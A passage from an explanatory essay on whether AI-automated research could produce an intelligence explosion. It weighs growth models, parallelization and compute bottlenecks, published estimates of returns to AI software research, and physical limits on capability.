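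That last figure looks a little low. The integrated equation gives about 80 years of progress for ten annual doublings of the workforce, and the full century takes an increase of about 2,700-fold. A 250-fold increase would also be enough if all of it came on the first day.

Both requirements are small compared with the growth they expect in AI research effort. In their conservative scenario, AI reaches parity with human researchers only after developers have stopped scaling up training. Better algorithms and more chips for running the models still raise AI research effort fivefold each year, or about ten million times in a decade. They calculate that this would bring more than 300 years of progress. (Their closing summary puts the increase at ten billion-fold, but their table and the yearly rate both give ten million.) In the aggressive scenario, effort grows 25-fold each year.

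MacAskill and Moorhouse's method of counting researchers is a weak point. They treat cognitive labour as roughly proportional to the computing power used to run the models multiplied by the effective computing power used to train them. The first factor is easy to defend, because twice as many chips can run twice as many copies. It is much less clear that a model trained with ten times the effective computing power is worth ten times as many researchers. It might be worth far more than that if it can solve problems older models can't, or it might be worth only slightly more than an older model.

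They also accept that fields with slow or expensive experiments will speed up less, so they raise the required increase in thinking from 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold.

A formula in one of their footnotes supports roughly that number. It replaces S with C^0.7 · P^0.3, where C is thinking and P is physical labour and equipment. The exponents reflect labour's share of research spending, which is about 70%. With P fixed, C must make a larger initial jump and then grow about 43% faster, and over ten years it has to rise about twelve times as much as before. But under this formula extra thinking can always make up for missing equipment, so ten million times as much thinking in the same laboratories would make progress more than 4,000 times as fast.

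Another footnote poses a stronger challenge to their argument. It tries a formula, suggested by the economist Phil Trammell, in which the growth rate rises only with the logarithm of research effort. The reasoning is that AI researchers would first do the work that is easiest to divide up, then have little useful to do except wait for experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse choose the units so that a little extra effort today has the same effect as in their main model. A ten-million-fold increase in effort then raises the growth rate from 1.5% to 19.6% a year, about 13 times, whereas their main model with λ = 0.75 would speed up progress almost 180,000 times from the same starting point. The logarithmic version also leaves out rising difficulty. They concede that on this version "the case no longer seems clear", though they still think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

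### How many researchers can work at once

Trammell has since developed the objection further in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). In Jones's equation, a large enough workforce can make technology advance arbitrarily fast, even if λ is small. Trammell argues that this can't be right, using the example of a robot factory. However many of today's engineers join the team, they will not double the factory's productivity in the next ten minutes. They have to find an improvement, install it and test it, and they will probably need several rounds, each depending on the results of the last.

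Better tools could let more of the work happen at the same time. For example, the engineers could test many changes at once if they had an accurate simulator of the production line. Trammell calls such tools "parallelization technology". In his model, the amount of useful research is the smaller of the research effort available and the effort that current tools can divide up, coordinate and put back together.

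Suppose today's tools can support at most 50 times today's research effort. A workforce fixed at 1,000 times today's size would then make progress no faster than one at 50 times. With λ = 1, a century's progress would take two years, rather than the five weeks it would take without this limit. If the tools' capacity doubled every year, it would take about 15 months.

The constraint limits the pace of progress but not its final level. Even if capacity stayed at 50 times today's effort forever, A would still have no maximum in Jones's equation. Trammell also says his argument doesn't imply a hard physical limit on progress, because people with better tools, including better robots, might rebuild the factory much more quickly.

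AI research has bottlenecks of this kind too. One is that computations often have to wait for earlier ones to finish. A laboratory with more chips can run more experiments side by side, but it needs faster chips or better methods to finish any one of them sooner. It also can't avoid the waiting by trying every possible combination of parameter values at once. A model with ten trillion parameters has so many combinations that storing them all with today's technology would take a structure too large for light to cross in the age of the universe.

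The other bottleneck is coordination. A million AI researchers are useful only if they can work on a million different things and learn from each other's results. Copies of a model should be easier to coordinate than people, partly because they can share code and experimental records immediately. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time increase in how many can usefully work together. But copies also tend to think alike, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He still expects developers to eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones.

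The constraint becomes more important if better technology keeps adding AI researchers. Trammell distinguishes three cases:

- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research effort grows, it never holds anyone back, and the usual models give the right answer.
- If it improves faster than technology in general but more slowly than research effort, progress still accelerates without limit, though less quickly.
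- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate but won't make it keep rising.

In Jones's equation with λ = 1, the last case arises when the tools' capacity grows only as fast as A^β. The growth rate then stays constant, however many researchers are added.

Some limit of this kind is hard to deny, but nobody knows where it is. If today's tools could support a million times today's research effort, a workforce a thousand times larger would not reach the limit. Past data won't settle the question because, on Trammell's own account, people have usually been short of researchers, not of ways to use them.

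He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents a well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how much each group achieves in a fixed time. The LessWrong post *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* quotes another proposal from his full paper. Researchers could examine past improvements to such a training program and ask which ones people could have found simultaneously and which made sense only after an earlier one.

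### When experiments are the scarce input

Even research that can be divided perfectly among AI workers may require more than thinking, which would limit how much they could speed it up. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer design, gives a rough idea of this effect. Duraisamy (2025) applies it to science in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*. If AI speeds up 40% of the work 90-fold and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job goes only about 1.65 times as fast. Even if a fraction f of the work became instantaneous, the whole job would go only 1/(1 − f) times as fast, or twice as fast when f is one half. Duraisamy acknowledges that the analysis is simplified and assumes the bottlenecks stay the same.

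Economists use a more flexible formula, which has a constant elasticity of substitution between inputs. Let C be the amount of thinking and E the amount of experimental work, both equal to 1 today. Useful research effort is then

S = (½ · C^ρ + ½ · E^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The parameter ρ describes how well one input can replace the other. When ρ is 1, the two inputs are perfect substitutes. When ρ is negative, each is essential.

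If ρ = −0.2 and C grows without limit, C^−0.2 shrinks to zero, leaving only the experimental half of the formula, and S approaches (½)^(−5), or 32. With λ = 1, progress can never be more than 32 times as fast as people would make it from the same technology level, however much thinking AI adds. A thousand times as much thinking gives a pace about 10 times today's, and a million times as much gives about 24 times.

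The cap depends enormously on ρ:

| ρ | Pace with 1,000 times the thinking | Pace with unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 times | no limit |
| −0.1 | 18 times | 1,024 times |
| −0.2 | 10 times | 32 times |
| −0.5 | 3.8 times | 4 times |
| −1 | 2 times | 2 times |
| −2.3 | 1.3 times | 1.3 times |

The top row, where ρ approaches 0, is the kind of formula MacAskill and Moorhouse use for laboratories, here with equal exponents. The row for −1 matches Amdahl's law with half the work sped up. Between these rows, a small change in ρ reduces the speed-up from a thousandfold to 32-fold. An economist would need data on research teams with vastly more thinking per experiment than any team has had so far to distinguish these two cases.

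Capping the pace of progress at 32 times today's also limits how far AI can raise the level of technology, A, by a given date. With β = 3, unlimited thinking would leave A only about 3.2 times higher in the long run than it would have been without AI. But the cap doesn't put a ceiling on A. Doubling the number of experiments, E, would raise the cap to 64 times today's pace, so robots that run laboratories cheaply would raise it too.

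AI could also get more out of each experiment. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that if experiments were scarce, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human thought to designing the best ones and analysing the results. They also expect simulations to replace many physical tests. For example, they estimate that laboratories would have needed about 80 years to determine as many protein structures as AlphaFold predicted in one year. But AlphaFold learned from structures already found by experiment, and MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that experiments provide details its predictions lack. AI would have less to learn from in a field without comparable data.

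People can also move to the work that AI cannot do. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) models a laboratory with a fixed budget and a long list of essential tasks, some done by machines and some by people. If machines become infinitely good at half the tasks, and the tasks replace each other as poorly as in the row for −1, the speed-up is fourfold rather than twofold, because the laboratory can put twice as many people on each remaining task.

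In his model, a small improvement in the machines speeds up progress by the percentage improvement multiplied by the machines' share of research spending. When machines account for 30% of spending, making them 10% better speeds up progress by about 3%. As the machines improve, the laboratory spends a growing share of its budget on people for the remaining tasks, so each further improvement helps less. Taking over new tasks raises the machines' share again, which is why a somewhat clumsy robot that can do a new laboratory job may speed up progress more than another advance in reasoning.

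### Weak links

Most of these bottlenecks would disappear if AI and robots could do everything. The predictions of growth models differ greatly depending on whether automation stops just short of that. Clancy's *What if we could automate invention* explains a result by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. In his example, each step forward takes twice as much work as the last. The number of human inventors grows by 0.7% a year, which is enough for one step a century. Suppose machines also take over 2.3% of the remaining tasks each year, and every task is still necessary. People then move into the remaining tasks, and the number working on each grows by 3% a year, enough for a step about every 23 years.

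In a model Clancy discusses, the pace of technological progress depends on how fast people hand tasks over to machines, and is the same whether machines already do 1% of the tasks or 99%. Progress accelerates without limit only once machines do all of them. Clancy adds that one could put a maximum on technology in such a model, and progress would follow the same course until it reached that maximum.

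In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Charles Jones and Tonetti estimate the effect of these "weak links" on the whole US economy. They assume that tasks are very poor substitutes for one another, with an elasticity of 0.3 (the bottom row of the table above). On that assumption, output would rise by only 18% if machines became infinitely productive at the tasks that now account for a third of national income. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones gives an example from research. Computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

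That 18% is for a case in which machines take over no further tasks. Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which new ideas improve the machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the resulting output pays for more research. If machines keep improving as fast as they have across private business, growth rises only to about 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. If all machines improve as fast as computers have, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040. Income in the model then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

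Even a small share of tasks that machines cannot do eventually limits growth. If machines became infinitely good at 95% of tasks but could never do the other 5%, output would be about 3.6 times higher, and growth would eventually fall to the rate at which people get better at the remaining 5%, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year. These tasks cap output at any one time and slow its growth, but output has no final maximum as long as people keep getting better at them. Technology that could do these tasks would remove the limit.

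In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes much of the gap between economists' and AI researchers' forecasts to this idea. The evidence for the size of the effect is weaker than the case for the idea itself. Jones and Tonetti estimated how many tasks machines had taken over since 1950 by asking ChatGPT, a step they call "heroic". Their main estimate is that machines in private business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the same kinds of task. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, that minimum falls to 0.1 points. They describe their numbers as preliminary.

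Their simulations are also about income, and may be of little use for estimating how fast science could go. In the model, research uses a fixed share of everything the economy produces, so the same weak links hold back research and the rest of the economy equally. A shortage of people to run kindergarten classrooms, one of the jobs they expect machines to struggle with, would slow physics as much as a shortage of laboratory technicians. But a well-funded AI research programme could hire the technicians and buy the equipment it needed, and would have to wait only for the tasks its own research required.

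## Whether AI that improves AI can outrun rising difficulty

AI that does AI research might increase its own research capacity, because each improvement it finds could let the same chips run more or better AI researchers. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good considered the extreme case of a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity. It would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could build a better successor, which could in turn build a better one. Good thought this would "unquestionably" produce an "intelligence explosion".

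His argument leaves out rising difficulty. If each improvement takes much more research than the last, the successors may arrive more and more slowly even though each is a better researcher.

### The case against an explosion

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, questions whether self-improving AI would quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. His case from research productivity can be set out in four steps:

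1. Ideas get harder to find as research advances.
2. AI research is no exception.
3. Research effort cannot grow fast enough to make up for the difficulty.
4. So we should not expect the intelligence of AI to keep growing explosively.

Thorstad supports the claim about ideas with figures on drugs, crops and chips. US regulators approved more than forty drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. He argues that AI research will also become less productive, because AI depends on chips and the productivity of chip research fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. He accepts that AI systems would cope better than people with a large body of knowledge, but he thinks running out of easy discoveries is "a feature of problems, not agents", so new researchers cannot escape it.

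Thorstad's argument needs the claim about research effort, but he does not state it as a separate premise. He says in a footnote that falling research productivity concerns how much a given amount of research achieves, not how much research AI will supply. He supports the claim mainly by listing obstacles. Self-improvement could be held up by its slowest step, by the time it takes to build factories, or by shortages of energy and capital. He also argues that more computing power adds little intelligence. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reserves, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains on the usual measures.

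Thorstad's conclusion is about growth rates. He thinks an explosion is an extraordinary prediction, and that its defenders need to give strong evidence for it but have not. He doesn't claim that an explosion is physically impossible.

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in a 2017 essay that self-improving systems "cannot achieve exponential progress in practice" because of bottlenecks, diminishing returns and counter-reactions. Crivello quotes and disputes the essay in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*. Chollet's main example is civilisation, which has long used its own discoveries to make more discoveries but, he says, advances at a roughly linear pace. In *The Singularity is not coming*, Chollet makes a similar argument about science. The number of scientists has grown exponentially and they build on each other's results, yet he finds that progress is linear, and he expects the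 intelligence of a self-improving AI to stagnate.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute answered Chollet's 2017 essay in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He asked only whether Chollet's arguments support their conclusion, and did not try to show that an explosion will happen. He wrote that people should reject an invalid argument against an explosion even if explosions are impossible.

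Diminishing returns mean that each improvement requires more resources than the last, but a self-improving system also gains resources as it improves. Whether progress slows depends on whether the resources required grow faster than the resources available, and neither diminishing returns nor the example of civilisation is enough to tell us. A scientific discovery adds to the number of human scientists only indirectly, through population and wealth, over decades, whereas a discovery that halves the computing power an AI researcher needs could double the number of AI researchers within days.

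### When research effort grows with the technology

Jones's equation can show what it would take for progress to accelerate. Suppose AI systems do all the AI research on a fixed stock of chips. Let the technology level, A, be the efficiency of their software, measured by how many AI researchers of a given quality the chips can run. Research effort is then S = C · A, where C is the effort the chips would supply if A were 1. Putting this into the equation for the growth rate gives

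growth rate of A = δ · C^λ · A^(λ−β)

Doubling A now has two effects. It doubles research effort, which multiplies the pace of progress by 2^λ, and it makes further ideas harder to find, which divides the pace by 2^β. Progress speeds up if λ is larger than β, or equivalently, if the returns to research, r = λ/β, exceed 1.

We can estimate r from past data without knowing λ or β separately. When effort grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at r = λ/β times that rate, as in the earlier examples. So r is the number of times the technology doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If one doubling of effort produces more than one doubling of efficiency, the system gets back more effort than it put in.

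(Ord writes r for a different quantity, the exponent 1 + λ − β on A in the combined equation. Growth accelerates when either number exceeds 1, but the numbers themselves differ. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.3, the returns to research are 2 and Ord's exponent is 1.3. Here r always means λ/β.)

The table shows what happens if λ is 0.6 and the first doubling takes one month.

| β | r | Each doubling takes | Thousandfold gain | Millionfold gain |
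|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 | 19% less time than the last | 4.7 months | 5.2 months |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 7% less time | 7.5 months | 11 months |
| 0.6 | 1 | the same time | 10 months | 20 months |
| 0.75 | 0.8 | 11% more time | 17 months | 64 months |

In the top two rows, the doubling times shrink so fast that they add up to a finite total, and A becomes infinite after about 5 and 15 months respectively. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally. The infinite value is a sign that the equation must stop describing the real process before then.

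In the bottom row, progress slows from the start, but A still rises a thousandfold in less than a year and a half. Over the first few doublings, the starting speed matters as much as r. An AI workforce with r a little below 1 could therefore change a great deal before anyone noticed the slowdown. If the first doubling took years, even a workforce with r a little above 1 would take a long time to accelerate much.

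Measuring A by the number of researchers it supplies also answers part of Thorstad's point about computing power. He is right that a program's chess rating rises by a roughly constant amount each time its computing power doubles, though the rating scale is itself logarithmic. But this version of the feedback loop only requires the same chips to run more AI researchers, not more intelligent ones, which is why Ord calls the result a "labour explosion". Whether a huge number of similar researchers could then work out how to create a much more intelligent one is a separate question.

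### What the chip record implies

Thorstad's own example looks very different when we calculate r, the number of times chip density doubled for each doubling of research effort. Density grew by about 35% a year and effort by about 6.8%, so r was roughly 5. Between 1971 and 2014, density doubled about 21 times and effort only about four times.

The 18-fold fall in research productivity is compatible with this because it reflects how much research the industry added, not how much its technology improved as a result. Density grew at a nearly constant rate, so research productivity had to fall by the same factor as effort rose. If another industry had also increased its research 18-fold over those years, but its technology had improved by only 1% a year, its research productivity would have fallen 18-fold too, and its r would have been about 0.15.

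Suppose denser chips had supplied the researchers who designed the next chips, in proportion to their density. Each doubling of density would then have doubled research effort, but keeping to the old schedule required only about 15% more effort per doubling. With λ = 1, the next doubling would have taken a little over half as long as the last. So a field can be a clear example of ideas getting harder to find and still have returns far above the level required for an explosion.

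However, the calculation counts the industry's research but not the capital that went into its factories, and Thorstad notes that a new semiconductor plant now costs billions of dollars. It also leaves out research that chipmakers drew on from elsewhere, such as work by university physicists. Including these inputs would lower r. Adding the outside research alone would be unlikely to bring r below 1, because total research effort would have had to double as often as density did, growing about two-million-fold in 43 years. But however many designers there are, they can't use a denser chip until someone has built a factory to make it, so a feedback loop that ran through chips would have to wait for construction.

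Other fields have much lower returns. With λ = 1, a β of 3 for the US economy gives an r of about a third, and the figures for corn and soybeans give an r of about 0.15. If returns in AI software were as low as those for corn, self-improvement would soon become very slow, whereas with returns like those for chips, rising difficulty would slow it only slightly.

### Estimates for AI software

An intelligence explosion is most likely to happen in software, because copying software requires no factory. In a software intelligence explosion, better software makes AI progress accelerate and keep accelerating, even with a fixed stock of chips. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson estimated r, the returns to software research. They compared how fast AI software had improved with how fast the number of researchers had grown, and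 concluded that r is probably above 1.

To measure improvement, Eth and Davidson looked at how much less computing power an AI system needs each year to reach the same performance. By this measure, efficiency doubled about every 15 months in image recognition, every four to six months in translation, and every 25 days in the video game Dota, though the Dota figure covers a short period. For language models, Epoch AI estimated that the computing power needed for training halved about every eight months. An informal analysis found that the cost of running a model of given quality halved about every 3.6 months, but this partly reflects cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Eth and Davidson settled on a doubling time of six months for efficiency in both training and running. At that rate, r would be 1 if research effort also doubled every six months, and 4 if it doubled every two years.

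Tadepalli collects several such estimates and adds his own.

| Estimate | Field | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | several fields of AI | none given | 1 to 4 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
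| Tadepalli | running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

All the central values are far above those for crops or the whole economy, so AI software seems unusually responsive to research. But they cluster around 1, where the prediction changes from slowing to accelerating, and 1 falls well within four of the six ranges.

Tadepalli's model also drops the assumption that AI already does all the research. He separates efficiency, the amount of research a chip supplies on tasks AI can do, from capability, the share of research tasks AI can do. Each has its own returns, and both returns must exceed 1 for an explosion. If only efficiency improves fast enough, the tasks left to people limit the pace of research. If only capability improves fast enough, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks, and the AI workforce never grows.

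His estimate for efficiency is the ratio of its growth rate to that of research staff at leading laboratories. Efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year (0.92 in logarithmic terms) and staff about 2.4-fold (0.86), which gives 1.07.

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a complete list of research tasks. Tadepalli uses the time horizon calculated by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A system's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the system completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of its growth to software. From the lengths of 96 test tasks, he infers that each doubling automates about 60% of the research work that still needs people. This gives capability returns of 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22.

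That number depends on the assumption that tasks differ mainly in length. An AI system might manage any software task that takes a person a month and still fail at a shorter task, such as choosing a promising research question, because it gets no clear feedback on its choices. The seemingly comfortable margin could also disappear within Tadepalli's range.

When he drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both conditions held in 49% of the draws. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, since he chose the ranges to span weak published estimates. Most of the uncertainty comes from one input, the growth of efficiency. No explosion occurred in the fifth of draws where efficiency grew slowest, but one occurred in 85% of the fifth where it grew fastest.

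Estimates of that input differ by more than a factor of ten. From the prices of open models, Gundlach and colleagues estimated that the computing power needed to reach a fixed score on a science test fell by a factor of 3.2 a year. Using that estimate alone would make r about 1.4. In another study, they retrained older kinds of model with and without later innovations. They could account for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but only a 2.6-fold gain was independent of the size of the training run. Using the 2.6-fold figure alone would make r about 0.1.

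The second finding weakens the case for an intelligence explosion without more chips. It suggests that many of the best software ideas helped as much as they did because developers were also using far more computing power. If developers had stopped buying chips in 2012, the same ideas might have achieved much less. But the finding concerns training. The size of an AI workforce depends most on how efficiently models run, and gains there may depend less on scale.

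### Whether experiments would hold back AI researchers

AI systems that do research need chips to run experiments as well as to run on. The estimates above mostly divide software progress by growth in the number of researchers, but laboratories were also adding computing power for experiments over the same years. Some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from the extra experiments. If so, adding AI researchers without adding chips would achieve less than the estimates imply.

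Suppose research effort equals the number of researchers raised to the power 1/3, multiplied by the number of experiments raised to the power 2/3. If AI doubles the number of researchers while experiments stay fixed, research effort rises by only 26%. Returns to overall research effort would then have to exceed 3, rather than 1, for progress to accelerate.

But Eth and Davidson point out that past improvements in software efficiency have let researchers run more experiments and training runs on the same chips. If greater efficiency doubles both the number of experiments and the number of researchers, research effort doubles as before and the threshold returns to 1. Much therefore depends on whether AI researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. If only experiments at the scale of the largest models are informative, and those models use all the available chips, better software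 won't let researchers run many more of these experiments.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how easily researchers can replace computing power, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 and two versions of the constant-elasticity formula from the previous section. At one end of the range of estimates, researchers can readily replace computing power. At the other, the two are useful only in fixed proportions, so extra AI researchers would soon contribute nothing without more computing power.

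Four companies over eleven years make a small sample, and only DeepMind existed for the whole period. Whitfill, Wu and seven other economists later described the pair's findings as inconclusive. A laboratory could get better evidence by randomly assigning its teams different amounts of labour and computing power. The nine economists acknowledge that this would be expensive, and suggest asking research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

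### How strong the feedback is now

The paper by the nine economists, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, takes a different approach. It asks how strong the feedback from AI to AI research is today, while people still do much of the work. Progress accelerates without any growth in staff or chips if the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

- the returns to research, here counting experiments as part of research effort;
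- how much a more capable AI raises research effort;
- how much more efficient software raises the capability of AI.

They use a value of 1 for the returns to research because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests. Tripling software efficiency adds about seven points on that index.

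Each point therefore has to raise research productivity by about 15%. Seven such points would triple it, just enough to offset the rising difficulty from a tripling of efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from engineers' reports about their own work that each point has added only about 9% since the launch of AI coding agents. Seven points at that rate almost double research productivity, so the feedback exists but is too weak to sustain itself. The product of the three numbers is about 0.6.

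This rough calculation is the most direct evidence against an explosion already being under way, but its inputs are uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that software efficiency is growing tenfold a year instead of threefold. Changing only that figure raises the returns to research to about 2.1 and the product to about 1.2, which is above the threshold. The returns could also be lower than they assumed, if research inputs have recently grown much faster than threefold a year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

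The 9% figure is also weak. Technical workers surveyed by METR thought AI had made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic reported about 4 times for its own staff using Claude Mythos Preview. People may misjudge how much a tool helps them, and an engineer who writes code four times as fast doesn't make a laboratory's research four times as fast if experiments take most of the time.

Cunningham and colleagues find that the feedback has been getting stronger. In a note for METR (2026), two of them call the calculation "very loose" and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. They don't think the evidence for any of the possible bottlenecks is overwhelming.

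The test also holds chips and staff fixed, which no company is doing. More capable AI brings in revenue and investment that pay for more chips, which creates a second feedback loop. Laboratory staff has been growing two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. Growth like that can keep software improving exponentially even when r is below 1, just as growing inputs did for chip density. But inputs can't keep growing this fast once AI takes up a large share of the economy's resources.

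### The time each cycle takes

Even with high returns, an improvement helps find the next one only after someone has built and tested it. Ord calls the time for one cycle of this feedback loop the "generation time". It ranges from seconds for an agent that rewrites its own instructions, to months for training a new model, to decades for replacing the lithography machines that make chips.

Jones's equation ignores this delay, so every tiny improvement helps immediately. Ord shows how much the delay matters with a model in which each cycle adds A² to A. If A starts at 2 and each cycle takes a month, A is 6 after one month, 42 after two, 1,806 after three and about 3.3 million after four. The continuous version reaches infinity after half a month. With monthly cycles, A is finite after any finite number of steps, but it grows far faster than any exponential.

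For A to become infinite by some date, infinitely many cycles must fit in before it, so the generation time must shrink towards zero fast enough. The two sums used earlier for shrinking gains also illustrate how fast that is. If the nth cycle takes 1/n months, the total time is infinite, so A is still finite at any date. If it takes 1/n^1.01 months, all the cycles fit into about 101 months. Ord proves that A becomes infinite in finite time exactly when the cycle times have a finite sum and the gains have an infinite one.

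In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff proposed a scenario in which AI systems take over the work of doubling computer speeds, and each doubling makes them work twice as fast. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on, with computer speed reaching infinity at the end of year four.

A minimum cycle time prevents speed from becoming infinite but leaves the early growth unchanged. Suppose no cycle can take less than a month. The first five doublings still take just under four years, after which speed doubles once a month. One year later, the computers are about 130,000 times as fast as at the start, so someone living through that year would hardly notice the effect of the limit.

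Eth and Davidson treat the months needed to train a new model as one of the two main obstacles to a software explosion. They argue that developers can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next training run. A fourfold gain, for example, could halve the training time and still double the effective computing power used to train the new model. Capability then grows more slowly, but training cycles keep getting shorter.

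Ord doubts that anyone could shorten them indefinitely. The cycles that take seconds change only a small part of an AI system, and he expects them to run out of improvements quickly if the underlying model stays the same. He thinks the likeliest course is that AI research speeds up while machines replace the slow human steps, then settles into fast exponential growth once the cycles are about as short as they can be, and eventually levels off. (Limits on how many researchers can usefully work at once, discussed in the previous section, would also hold down the pace.)

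### How long an acceleration could last

Thorstad's strongest point is that an intelligence explosion needs returns to stay high while intelligence grows by many orders of magnitude. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that more intelligent designers build proportionately more intelligent machines, and gave the example of Alan Turing, whose designs led to the computer. Thorstad replies that this example is evidence only about an early moment in computing, when the easy ideas were still available.

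The same objection applies to the estimates of r. The price data behind one of Tadepalli's inputs cover April 2024 to November 2025, when efficiency rose about sixfold. Even if r were measured perfectly at 1.5 over that range, we would not know its value after another thousandfold gain. Thorstad cites a 1960 model that fitted past population growth and implied an infinite population by 2026. The growth rate had been rising for centuries, but it began to fall soon after the model appeared.

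Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar way an acceleration in AI could end. Suppose a training run has two processes that use equal computing power, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Progress may accelerate at first, but even if AI reduces the computing power for that process to zero, the run still needs half as much as before. They expect such temporary accelerations because AI is much better at improving things that are easy to check, such as a program's speed, than at inventing new model designs. An acceleration could also be confined to AI research and a few similar fields, and have little effect on work whose results are hard to check.

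But a temporary acceleration can still produce large gains. In the top row of the earlier table, λ is 0.6, β is 0.3 and the first doubling takes a month. If β starts there but rises by 0.03 with every doubling, the returns to research start at 2 and fall to 1 after ten doublings, so progress stops accelerating at that point and then slows. By then efficiency has risen a thousandfold. The next ten doublings take about as long as the first ten, and the whole millionfold gain takes less than ten months. If the first doubling took six months, close to the recent pace, the same gain would take just under five years.

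## What could set an upper limit on AI capability

AI progress could be very fast for years and still end at some maximum. Ord lists six kinds of ceiling that could stop it, some much more permanent than others.

| Kind of ceiling | Example | Could a new method remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning itself | forecasting a chaotic system such as the weather | no |
| Intelligence per unit of resources | the best possible AI that runs on the energy of one star | no, though more resources would raise it |
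| Type of hardware | the best possible silicon chip | yes, a different kind of computer |
| Type of algorithm | the best possible neural network | yes, a different kind of algorithm |
| Training data | skills that nobody has put into words | often, by collecting or generating new data |
| Starting system | an AI that cannot fix its own weakest points | yes, by starting again from a different system |

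Ceilings on a type of hardware or algorithm are like the limit on single-junction solar cells, which engineers passed by building a different kind of cell. Ord points out that an intelligence explosion could stop well below the limits of reasoning itself, contrary to what people sometimes assume, for example because a system had become too large and complicated to improve. Explosions that began with different systems might then end at different levels.

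### Limits that apply to any reasoner

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days. If meteorologists measure today's weather twice as precisely, their forecast stays useful for two more days. If they measure it a million times as precisely, they gain only 40 days. A more intelligent forecaster could build a better model of the atmosphere but could not work out the missing measurements by reasoning alone.

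In some games, one player cannot win if the other plays correctly. Suppose two players take turns removing one, two or three counters from a pile of 20, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The second player can always win by taking enough counters each turn to make the two players' moves add up to four. Even the most intelligent player possible would therefore lose if they went first against a child who followed this rule.

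Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments. If two theories fit everything observed so far, thinking harder won't show which one is right.

*From AGI to ASI*, a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, adds several limits from physics and mathematics. Information cannot travel faster than light, and a finite space with finite energy can hold only a finite amount of information. No program can determine, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop. Building things and running experiments on living organisms also take time, however quickly an AI system thinks.

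These limits are real, but as the paper acknowledges, we can't easily tell from them whether a superintelligent AI could achieve particular things, such as curing ageing or simulating a whole human brain. Many of the mathematical limits also apply only to the worst case. For example, a delivery company that can't compute the shortest route can still find one that is nearly as short.

Intelligence has a theoretical maximum if it is defined as an agent's average score across every environment a computer could simulate, with simpler environments given more weight. AIXI, an idealised agent, reaches this maximum by considering all those environments with the same weighting, learning from what it observes and choosing the actions with the highest expected reward.

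No computer can run AIXI. Programs can get closer to it with more computing power, but the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts to make steady gains. Nobody can calculate a person's exact score, so we can't use the theory to work out how far above human intelligence the maximum lies.

### The physical limits of computing

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, estimated the distance to the limits in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by how efficiently software uses it. They call the work a rough research note, and their estimates leave out human constraints such as regulation.

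| Source of progress | Room for improvement | What it is based on |
|---|---|---|
| Software | about 13 orders of magnitude | human learning, plus guesses about how to improve on it |
| Chip technology | about 6 | the minimum energy needed to erase a bit |
| Chip production on Earth | about 5 | the solar energy available on Earth |
| Chip production in space | about 9 more | the total energy output of the sun |

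An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so the first three rows together give a factor of 10²⁴, and all four give 10³³.

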